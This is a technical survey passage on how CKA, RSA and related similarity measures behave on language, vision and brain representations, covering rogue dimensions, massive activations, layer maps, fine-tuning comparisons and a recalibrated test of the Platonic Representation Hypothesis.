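Most trained models exceed 0.5 because their updates are correlated, which makes the layers more alike than accumulation alone would. To test the residual connection's effect directly, Gahtan and colleagues weakened it in a small 12-layer language model. Mild weakening left the effective depth unchanged, and the layers became much less alike only when the weakening was strong enough to disrupt training. They also cite Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found that the Procrustes similarity between adjacent layers was above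 0.99, but much lower after they removed the residual component. Neither experiment measured RBF CKA or RSA.

A layer can be useful even if its CKA score with the previous layer is near 1, because its update may be small compared with the residual stream and still change the model's answer. Consistent with this, Gahtan and colleagues found that their CKA summary was a poor guide to which layers one can remove.

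### Units with very large variance

In some transformers, a single unit largely determines which tokens look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined GPT-2, XLNet and the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa, all with 768 units per layer. They computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then recomputed it after removing the few units that contributed most. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of similarities is in effect an RSA score, based on cosine distance, between the full layer and the same layer without those units.

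| Layer | One unit removed | Three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

They report squared correlations, and the table gives the square roots. In XLNet, removing one unit out of 768 changes the pattern of similarities almost completely. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

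Timkey and van Schijndel call these units rogue dimensions. Each typically has a mean far from zero and a very large variance. In the last layer of XLNet, one unit averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. The large mean affects cosine distance but not CKA or Euclidean distance, while the large variance affects all three.

Linear CKA makes the effect severe because it weights by squared eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has 767 uncorrelated units with a standard deviation of 1 and one unit, uncorrelated with the rest, with a standard deviation of 10. The large unit has 12 per cent of the variance but 93 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Linear CKA between two such layers is 0.93 if they agree only on their large units, and 0.07 if they agree on everything except their large units. RBF CKA with σ at the median distance gives similar values here, because the distances vary too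 little for the Gaussian to level off.

A Spearman comparator protects RSA against one distant input, but it doesn't help much against a unit with a large variance. Such a unit affects the distance between nearly every pair of inputs, so it changes the order of the distances as well as their size.

The dominant units may have little effect on the network's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set the units that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers to zero, which hardly changed the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2 but had more effect in BERT. Two layers that lead to identical outputs can also have a low linear CKA, which comes arbitrarily close to 0 in one example by Yamins and Nayebi.

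The simplest remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarities then matched human ratings of word similarity better in almost every layer except the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the last layers of these models did about as well as the middle layers or better, although many people had believed that the last layers represent word meaning poorly. In earlier work using RSA, Davis and van Schijndel had found that GPT-2's middle layers contain human-like biases about causes that its final layers obscure, and rogue dimensions may be part of the reason.

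The test did not include CKA, for which standardisation has two drawbacks. It makes the score depend on which units the network uses, so rotating a layer's activations before standardising can change the score. It also gives units that contain mostly noise the same weight as all others.

### Tokens with massive activations

In many large language models, some tokens have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations are this extreme. They always occur in the same two units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

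The values hardly depend on the text, but the model relies on them. Sun and colleagues set the four activations to zero in one layer, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they instead fixed the activations at their average values, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent.

A first token with massive activations acts as a distant input in similarity scores, and every text has one. Suppose two models read many texts of 128 tokens each, with one row per token, and their representations have nothing in common except massive activations at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations put the first token about 3,000 from the origin, while an ordinary token is perhaps 30 away. If the ordinary tokens have an effective dimension of 50, the scores are approximately as follows.

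| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Pearson | 1.00 |
| RBF CKA, σ = median distance | 0.08 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Spearman | 0.05 |

Without the first tokens, all four scores would be about 0. If only one model has massive activations and their representations of all other tokens match, linear CKA drops to nearly 0, while RBF CKA is still about 0.96. Debiasing does not solve the problem, because there are many first tokens and they lie close together.

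A seemingly minor choice, whether to put a special start token before the text, can therefore change the score. Many models are designed to receive this token, but the researcher can leave it out. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop when there is no start token, and at the start token when there is one. If a researcher compares the two runs on only the words they share, only the run without a start token has a massive activation among its rows, so linear CKA between the model and itself could be close to zero.

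Averaging over tokens weakens the effect but does not remove it. Averaging T token vectors divides the first token's activation by T. If all texts have the same length, this adds nearly the same constant to each text's average, and centring removes most of it. If lengths vary, the average in the affected unit of LLaMA2-7B is about 26 for a text of 100 tokens and about 13 for a text of 200 tokens, while typical activations are below 1. Linear CKA between two such models then partly reflects the lengths of the texts, which are the same for both models.

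Gahtan and colleagues tested several ways of removing these effects from their averages:

- reading only the token after the start position, instead of averaging the passage;
- scaling every token vector to length 1 before averaging;
- removing the first principal component, or the first three, from each layer.

Gemma-3-12b was the only model whose average linear CKA between layers was below 0.5. With the same conversion as before, its average was 0.42, and each of the changes raised it to between 0.69 and 0.88. For Llama-3.1-8B, using only the token after the start position raised the average from 0.67 to 0.87. This change also replaced a whole passage with one early token, so the start token may not explain all of the increase. The experiment did not include RBF CKA or RSA.

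Removing extreme activations made the layers look more alike in both models, probably because only some layers have massive activations. These activations raise the scores among the layers that have them and lower the scores between those layers and the rest. Their size alone does not predict the net effect. The vector at the first position was up to 310 times the usual length in Llama and only 11 times in Gemma, but Gemma's average score was further from its corrected value.

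Newer models still have massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call them pervasive and trace them to a single input channel of one feed-forward sublayer, which produces a massive activation when that channel's value is extreme enough. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma-3 can exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit number format float16, and become infinite. Even one infinite value makes a similarity score meaningless, so anyone who records activations in float16 should check for infinite values before computing the score.

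### Which output, which tokens and which texts

The phrase "layer 10" doesn't specify which of the layer's activations a study used. In the layer-matching test on translation models, taking activations from a different point in the layer changed linear CKA's accuracy from 74 to 96 per cent.

The residual stream usually gives higher and more stable scores than the components that feed into it. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), which compares language models retrained several times, the residual stream was consistently more stable than the attention heads. The residual comparison used only 100 prompts. With that many inputs, two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 48 would have an uncorrected linear CKA of about 0.32, so the difference in scores between points in the model is more informative than the scores themselves.

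In other comparisons, it matters less where the activations are read. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measures CKA between a language model before and after reinforcement learning, at the residual stream and at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers. CKA varies across layers in much the same way at all three points, probably because both sublayers take the residual stream as input. It is lower for the feed-forward outputs than for the attention outputs, which suggests that training changed the feed-forward outputs more.

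For training a model in a 4-bit number format to imitate its full-precision original, *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) recommends comparing the outputs of whole transformer blocks. It advises against using activations taken before normalisation, because outliers and the scale of the residual stream strongly affect them. This advice is sensible, but one of the paper's reasons for using linear CKA is weaker. It calls invariance to uniform rescaling critical because the 4-bit format shifts the scale of each block of values separately, but that invariance does not cover separate shifts.

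Each row of the activation matrix can represent one token, the average over a text, or the last token of a text. Using one row per token gives a large sample, but tokens from the same text are not independent, and the massive activations are included. The average reflects the whole text but also depends on its length, as described above. The last token is popular for left-to-right models because only that token's activation can depend on the whole text, but it can reflect how the text ends more than what it is about. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) gives the example of a climbing article that ends by asking readers to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, many of its nearest neighbours end the same way.

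The choice of input texts can affect measured similarity as much as the choice of models. Wolfram and Schein used neighbour overlap to compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models had similar neighbours at all depths on ordinary web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction-following. Any measure computed from the same activations, including CKA, can be affected in this way. For this reason, *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports only changes in CKA on a fixed dataset, not absolute values.

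### Reading maps of layers

The first well-known CKA maps of transformers came from image models. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared all pairs of layers within vision transformers and within ResNets. The vision transformers had fairly uniform maps, with high similarity even between early and late layers. The ResNets had distinct stages, and their early and late layers were less similar. Across the two types of network, the lower half of the ResNet layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer layers.

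The residual stream can partly explain the uniform maps. Under the simple model above, the first and last of 24 layers would score only 0.04, so equal and unrelated updates alone cannot produce high similarity between distant layers. A large initial vector raises the score. If its covariance equals that of r updates added together, the score becomes (r + ℓ)/(r + m), which is 0.52 for the first and last layers when r = 24. Correlated updates raise the score further. ResNets also have residual connections, but they change the resolution and width of their representations between stages.

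In the same year, Phang and colleagues reported clusters of similar layers in fine-tuned language models. Such a cluster may sometimes be a stage of processing, but massive activations could also produce one. Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2022 that a few inputs with dominant activations can cause large blocks of similar layers in image networks. From the figures for LLaMA2-7B, we should expect a token-level linear CKA map to show one block from layer 2 to about layer 30, with scores close to 1. We would learn little from this block about how the model processes tokens without massive activations.

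This is a practical concern for methods that use the maps automatically. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) looks for boundaries between groups of layers in order to choose layers for speculative decoding, a technique in which a cheap predictor drafts tokens and the full model checks them. If M is the CKA map, the boundary score between layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 is

$$\delta_\ell=\lVert M_{\ell+1,:}-M_{\ell,:}\rVert_2$$

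which is large when two neighbouring layers have different similarities to the rest of the network. The rows of the activation matrices are single tokens. A peak early in the model could mark a real change in processing, or just the layer in which a massive activation appears. Repeating the calculation without the affected tokens would distinguish the two.

### Layers of different language models

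It is harder to establish whether separately trained language models have corresponding layers than whether neighbouring layers of one model are alike, because two models do not share a residual stream. The broadest evidence comes from Wolfram and Schein, who compared 24 open-weight models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activation after every layer for each of 2,048 web texts. At each layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance, then measured the share of these neighbours that two layers had in common. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.5 per cent.

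In the climbing example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. The similarity between the models therefore does not come only from obvious features of the texts that every layer detects.

In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths had more neighbours in common than other pairs of layers did. A resampling test that allows for the similarity of adjacent layers gave a p-value below 0.005 for each pair of models. The correspondence was sometimes uneven. Between Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the large model corresponded to a few of the small one. Matching layers were about as similar in the middle of the networks as at either end.

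The result depends on the texts. When one model processed book passages in English and the other processed the German translations, only a weak version of the pattern remained, mostly in the middle layers.

This is good evidence that different models arrange texts in similar neighbourhoods, and in a similar order through the layers. We cannot infer linear CKA from it, because neighbour overlap ignores how far apart distant texts are, while linear CKA gives most weight to those distances. Wolfram and Schein note that some earlier comparisons with other measures did not show the pattern, and they do not claim that their measure is the correct one.

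An informal experiment by a lone researcher new to the field used debiased CKA to compare the residual streams of six models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts. Each comparison covered nine depths per model, or 81 pairs of layers.

| Comparison | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
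| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |

For models from different families, none of 500 random shuffles of the inputs gave scores as high as the observed ones, so the similarity is real but weak. The averages include layers at very different depths, which should lower them. The highest values are the maximum of 81 scores, so they somewhat overstate the similarity. The two Llama models share a tokeniser and probably much of their training data, so their high score is not a fair example of similarity between independent models.

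To test whether the similarity was useful, the researcher also fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and applied a classifier across the two models. Between the two Llama models, a classifier that recognised sports articles was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for one trained directly on the target model. Between Gemma and Qwen it was right 71 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent. A sentiment classifier transferred between Gemma and Qwen had an accuracy close to guessing. These results fit the CKA scores, but they include only one cross-family pair and come from one unreviewed experiment.

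The strong correspondence in neighbours and the weak CKA are compatible, because the same texts may be closest to each other in two models whose directions of largest variance differ. Units with extreme variance that are specific to each model family would lower linear CKA further. The two experiments also differ in models, texts and possibly tokens. Computing both measures on the same activations, with and without standardising the units, would be more informative than comparing the published numbers.

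### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Comparing a model with a further-trained copy of itself avoids some of these difficulties, because both versions have the same width, depth and tokeniser and start from the same weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why language models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones, than by supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce given answers.

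In their language-model experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They then compared the original model's representations with those of trained versions that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, using random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task as inputs. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

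Readers could easily quote these numbers as CKA scores, and the caption of the figure calls them that. The measure is in fact CKNNA, a variant of CKA restricted to near neighbours. It starts from the same centred Gram matrices but keeps only the entries for pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models. It then takes the cosine of what is left:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

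Here K̄ and L̄ are the centred Gram matrices, and α_ij is 1 for the pairs kept and 0 for the others. A pair that is close in only one model drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, so losing a neighbour does not by itself lower the score. Ordinary linear CKA on the same activations could be higher or lower than 0.56. Shenfeld and colleagues also do not say in their description of the comparison which layer they used or how they turned a paragraph into one vector. Such choices can change a linear CKA average by 0.2 or more, as the results for Gemma and Llama show.

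The difference between 0.94 and 0.56 is still large, and both values come from the same measure and texts, so it is reasonable to conclude that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's arrangement of unrelated texts more. It is less clear whether this is true of supervised fine-tuning in general. The supervised answers for mathematics and science came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. In a small image experiment, a network given supervised training on a reinforcement-trained network's answers forgot no more than that network had. The source of the answers may therefore matter more than the training method.

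The scores also do not establish that changed representations cause forgetting. In the same image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict forgetting from several quantities. The change in the network's output probabilities on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in activations explained only 52 to 55 per cent. The activation measures were plain distances, not CKNNA, but the results make it less likely that a single measure of representational change would explain forgetting on its own.

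The high score after reinforcement learning also applies only to texts unrelated to the training. *The Reasoning Trap* used prompts that required reasoning with tools, which was close to what its model had practised. It describes a drift in the residual stream that spread through the layers after reinforcement learning. The two models and measures differ, so the amounts of change are not comparable. But the instruction-tuned Gemma was also similar to its original on web text and different on instructions, so a study that uses only unrelated texts may miss most of what fine-tuning changed.

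## Studies that ran CKA and RSA on the same data

Testing whether the choice between CKA and RSA changes a conclusion requires running both on the same activations. Few studies have done this, although researchers routinely treat the two as separate methods, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out.

The most detailed comparison is in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, where Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla analysed brain responses to photographs. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared image models in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared language models in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*. Each study used a different version of RSA.

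| Study | What it compares | Inputs | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla | Brain regions of eight people | 1,000 images | Correlation distance; Pearson, then Spearman | Debiased |
| Bo and colleagues | 19 image models | 160 to 1,500 images in each of 20 datasets | Correlation distance; Kendall | No correction mentioned |
| Klabunde and colleagues | 11 language models | Fewer inputs than units | Euclidean distance; Spearman | Not debiased |

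Kendall's correlation, like Spearman's, uses only rank order.

### Brain responses to scenes

Eight people viewed the same 1,000 photographs up to three times each in an fMRI scanner. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 180 regions, computed an RDM for every region in every person, and then correlated each region's RDMs across people. The correlations were highest in three areas: early visual cortex, a ventral area that responds to the layout of scenes, and the lateral occipitotemporal cortex (LOTC), which responds to motion, people and animals.

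Replacing the Pearson correlation with Spearman's hardly changed the map (correlation 0.99 across regions). Debiased linear CKA also picked out the three areas, and its scores correlated at 0.91 with the original ones. But it gave LOTC a higher score relative to early visual cortex, which had the highest scores under RSA. The two measures therefore agree on which areas respond similarly in different people, but may differ on where the similarity is greatest.

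In the same study, the order of the regions in the left hemisphere had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their order in the right. This is close to the 0.91 for RSA and CKA, so switching from RSA to CKA changed the scores roughly as much as switching hemispheres did.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute the shift towards LOTC to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. LOTC has such a component, which separates images with people or animals from the rest. Removing the strongest shared component lowered the RSA score by 30 per cent in LOTC, but by only 8 per cent in early visual cortex and 4 per cent in the ventral area.

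However, Pearson RSA also gives most weight to dominant components, so their size alone does not explain the shift. The shape of the distribution may matter too. Suppose two people share a direction along which the images have variance v, and their other directions are unrelated. Linear CKA weights the shared direction by v², however the images are spread along it. Pearson RSA on squared distances weights it by the variance of the squared distances along it, which is

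$$2v^2(\kappa+1)$$

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the images' deviations from the mean, divided by v². For a normal distribution κ is 3 and the weight is 8v². Two tight clusters have a much lower kurtosis. People or animals appear in 65 per cent of the images, and for two clusters in that proportion κ is about 1.4 and the weight 4.8v².

RSA therefore gives a direction with two clusters only about 60 per cent of the weight that it gives a normally distributed direction with the same variance. Suppose CKA is 0.50 in two regions, and the images are normally distributed along every direction, except that they form two clusters along the shared direction in the second region. Pearson RSA is then 0.50 in the first region and 0.38 in the second. This would make LOTC look better under CKA than under RSA, as in the study. The real clusters are not perfectly tight, so the effect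 would be smaller. The formula also fits the earlier result that a single distant input affects Pearson RSA even more than CKA, because such an input raises the kurtosis.

The study's RSA used correlation distance, which normalises each response pattern, while its CKA used unnormalised responses. This difference could also explain the shift, but its effect cannot be separated from the other possible causes in this comparison.

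Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla also compared the brain regions with language models given captions of the images. In early visual and ventral areas, the RSA scores were near zero or negative. A negative score means that images far apart in the brain region tend to be close together in the language model. CKA has no negative values, apart from small ones that debiasing can produce by chance, so a researcher using only CKA could not distinguish this kind of mismatch from no relation.

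The choice of images affected the conclusions more than the choice of measure. When the researchers used only images without people or animals, most of the similarity in LOTC disappeared, as did most of the route linking LOTC to early visual cortex in their network of regions. Switching to CKA did not remove that route.

### Image models and their behaviour

Bo and colleagues asked which representational measures distinguish models in a way that matches differences in their behaviour. On each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on every model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output. They then compared the classifiers' answers in several ways, for example by checking whether two models got the same images wrong. This gave a table of behavioural similarity for all pairs of models, which they correlated with the corresponding table from each representational measure.

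| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA, Kendall | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The top three measures also best distinguished trained models from untrained ones. A researcher would have reached the same broad conclusions here with either CKA or RSA, but might have reached different ones with regression or CCA.

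The gap between 0.66 and 0.53 is harder to interpret. Linear CKA equals the average agreement between two heavily penalised linear decoders, so it is related by construction to a test that defines behaviour by linear classifiers. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that reading out the activations another way could give different results.

Sample size may also have affected CKA's correlation with behaviour. With 160 images and an effective dimension of 48, the chance baseline of uncorrected CKA is about 0.23, and it would vary from one pair of models to the next. This could have raised or lowered the correlation.

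The models also included untrained versions of four architectures. Trained and untrained models behave very differently, so some of the correlation probably reflects that difference alone. The results are weaker evidence on whether CKA or RSA ranks trained models better, and Bo and colleagues say they focused on coarse distinctions.

The choice of measure seems to matter more when models are ranked by their similarity to the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Soni and colleagues and by Ahlert and colleagues, for the finding that different alignment measures rank models inconsistently. The preprint by Soni and colleagues is now titled *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure*.

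The finding concerns alignment measures in general, so it is only weak evidence that CKA and RSA conflict. In Bo and colleagues' results, measures that compare inputs with each other tended to group together, while regression fell into a different group. Much of the inconsistency in brain rankings could therefore come from differences between regression and the other measures.

### Language models

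Klabunde and colleagues compared language models with about 7 billion parameters on prompts from Winogrande, which tests commonsense reasoning, and HumanEval, which tests programming. They used the last layer's activations at the final token. The patterns of similarity between models differed from measure to measure, including in the analysis that contained CKA and RSA. But they published the CKA and RSA scores only as heatmaps without numbers, so the paper does not establish which pairs of models the two measures ordered differently. The data are public, so someone could compute this.

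The paper reports an average rank correlation of 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval between four measures other than CKA and RSA, including Procrustes distance and a form of neighbour overlap. On Winogrande, Falcon stood out from the other models under Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap, while GPT-J and OPT stood out more under the other two measures. All four measures ignore rotation and uniform rescaling, so measures that ignore the same transformations can still rank models differently.

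Changing the prompts had about as large an effect as changing the measure. The average rank correlation between the results on Winogrande and HumanEval was 0.34. Some of the disagreement may be due to sample size, since HumanEval has only 164 problems. But the prompts also test different things. Every Winogrande prompt ends with the same words and asks for option 1 or 2, so the activations at the final token may mostly reflect which answer the model is about to give.

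For smaller language models, *ReSi* has numbers for both measures. The scores below come from its output test, with Spearman RSA on correlation distance.

| Model and texts | Linear CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence pairs | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ALBERT, sentence pairs | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| ALBERT, film reviews | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The two measures agree closely on BERT, and both fail for ALBERT on sentence pairs. On film reviews, representations are a better guide to predictions in BERT than in ALBERT when similarity is measured by CKA, but not when it is measured by RSA. With only ten networks per score, however, a gap of 0.2 could be due to chance.

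Debiasing CKA does not always make much difference. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the similarity of language models to their behaviour when they interact, using linear and RBF CKA, each with and without debiasing. On each of four text datasets, the four versions gave regression coefficients within 0.007 of one another. On the MATH mathematics problems, for example, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.154. The inflation from sample size must have been small in these data, or about the same for every pair of models. This supports using either kernel for that question, but the comparison did not include RSA.

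Some papers report both measures but use them for different purposes. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained 25 small language models, with five random seeds for each of five training corpora. It used linear CKA to compare the models with each other, and Spearman RSA on correlation distance to compare each model with brain recordings. Both analyses used the same sentences but compared different pairs of representations, so a difference between the CKA and RSA scores would not show that the measures disagree.

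### Agreement on groups and on rankings

A correlation between two measures can sound high even when they often order items differently. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed with correlation r, the share of pairs that the measures put in opposite order is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

This is 50 per cent for unrelated measures. The table applies the formula to the correlations above, with a small adjustment where the original figure is a rank correlation.

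| Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman RSA, brain regions | 0.99 | 4% |
| Pearson RSA and debiased linear CKA, brain regions | 0.91 | 14% |
| Eight measures, image models (average) | 0.58 | 30% |
| Four measures, language models on Winogrande (average) | 0.35 | 38% |

Only the second row compares CKA with RSA directly. Switching between them would reverse the order of about one pair of brain regions in seven, and many of these pairs would have nearly equal scores. The third row includes CKA and RSA along with six other measures. CKA and RSA probably agree with each other more than the average suggests, since both are based on comparisons between inputs. The last row includes neither.

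CKA and RSA mostly agree on coarse groupings. Both identified the same three brain areas and separated trained image models from untrained ones. Their rankings agree less reliably, because the order of two items with similar scores can depend on the measure.

There are exceptions even for coarse groupings. In Cui and colleagues' test, CKA was better than RSA at telling trained ResNets from random ones. In *ReSi*, CKA was better at separating one image network's random-label groups. RSA used ranks in both cases and CKA did not, which may account for part of the gap.

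Nearly all of these comparisons change the distance, the comparator and the centring at once when they switch from RSA to CKA, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference in results. Only the scene study changed a single setting, from Pearson to Spearman, and this made almost no difference. A clearer test would start with centred RSA on squared Euclidean distances, which equals linear CKA exactly, and then change one setting at a time on the same activations.

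## Do larger models really become more alike?

The similarity expected by chance rises with network width, which casts doubt on the popular claim that larger neural networks have more similar representations. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA to compare image classifiers of different widths and found that wider networks were more alike. Later re-tests have mostly used other models, so it is unclear how much of that result would remain after correcting for width.

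In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the much broader claim that networks' representations converge as the networks become larger and more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

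The best-known test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision models received the images, the language models received the captions, and the test treated each image and its caption as the same input. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

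*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend towards larger models becoming more alike when they used CKA, and proposed a measure based on nearest neighbours instead. CKA was therefore not the main evidence for the claim.

### Neighbour overlap and CKNNA

That measure is neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), which Wolfram and Schein later used to compare language models:

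$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in X, and N_Y(i) is the corresponding set in Y. Huh and colleagues used k = 10. In Koepke and colleagues' replication, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B scored 0.135, so an image and its caption shared an average of only 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours.

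The chance baseline of neighbour overlap is k/(n−1), because after shuffling, each neighbour in X has this probability of also being a neighbour in Y. For k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, the baseline is about 0.01, regardless of layer width.

CKNNA combines neighbour overlap with CKA. Let M_X be a table with a 1 wherever input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in X, and let M_Y be the same for Y. Let ⊙ stand for entrywise multiplication and let A = M_X ⊙ M_Y, which marks the neighbours that both models have. Gröger and colleagues define

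$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\langle H(A\odot K)H,\;H(A\odot L)H\rangle}{\lVert H(M_X\odot K)H\rVert_F\,\lVert H(M_Y\odot L)H\rVert_F}$$

This formula differs from the one given earlier for the study of fine-tuning, whose denominator included only common neighbours. Here the denominator includes all of each model's own neighbours, so a neighbour that only one model has lowers the score. Apart from the centring, CKNNA would equal neighbour overlap if all neighbours were equally similar. Agreement between the two measures therefore adds little evidence beyond what one of them provides.

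### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers who compare two models rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest, as Huh and colleagues did. Gröger and colleagues point out that this favours deeper models, because they have more pairs of layers and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

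Let M be the number of layer pairs, the product of the two models' depths. Suppose that for unrelated models every pair has the same average score μ, and that a score exceeds μ + t with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²), roughly as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

1. The probability that at least one of the M scores exceeds μ + t is at most M · exp(−t²/2σ²). This holds even if the layers of a model resemble each other.
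2. The bound falls below 1 once t is larger than σ√(2 log M), so the highest score is unlikely to be much further above μ than that.
3. Adding up the remaining probability gives, for at least two pairs,

$$\mathbb E[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

The value of σ√(2 log M) rises from 1.7σ for two 2-layer models, which have 4 pairs of layers, to 4.4σ for two 128-layer models, which have 16,384. Because this is only an upper limit, Gröger and colleagues also simulated models with 2 to 128 layers. All activations were independent random numbers, so the models shared no structure, and there were eight times as many units as inputs. The highest linear CKA between layers was still systematically greater for the 128-layer models than for the 2-layer ones.

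How much this matters depends on σ, which is small when there are many inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the average square of debiased CKA over all shuffles of n inputs is 2/(n(n−3)). With 1,024 inputs, a typical chance score therefore has a magnitude of about 0.0014. If such scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 16,384 is still below 0.01. The number of comparisons alone is therefore unlikely to produce a visible trend with this many inputs.

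Differences in effective dimension between the layers of real models have a larger effect. They give uncorrected CKA scores different chance baselines, and the maximum tends to come from a pair of layers with a high baseline. A deeper model has more layers that may have a high effective dimension. Depth therefore biases CKA largely through effective dimension, as width does, and the search over layers makes the bias worse.

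Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibrating the maximum itself:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order in all its layers. Recompute every score and record the highest again.
3. Repeat the second step 200 to 500 times, then find the threshold and rescale the observed maximum as for a single pair.

The shuffle must be the same in all layers because neighbouring layers are alike. Shuffling each layer separately would treat them as independent, which would usually make the threshold too high. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because two unrelated models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and about 38 of them would exceed a 5 per cent threshold by chance. In the simulation, scores calibrated this way still rose with depth, but calibrating the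 maximum itself removed the rise.

### The re-test on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the test of the Platonic hypothesis on 1,024 image–caption pairs from the same Wikipedia collection. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models from five families, giving 204 model pairs. Each layer had between about 200 and 8,200 units, or 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. They took each image's vector from a special summary token and averaged each caption's vectors over its tokens.

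For every pair of models, they took the highest score over all layer pairs, then correlated these scores with the language model's rank in Huh and colleagues' ordering by capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
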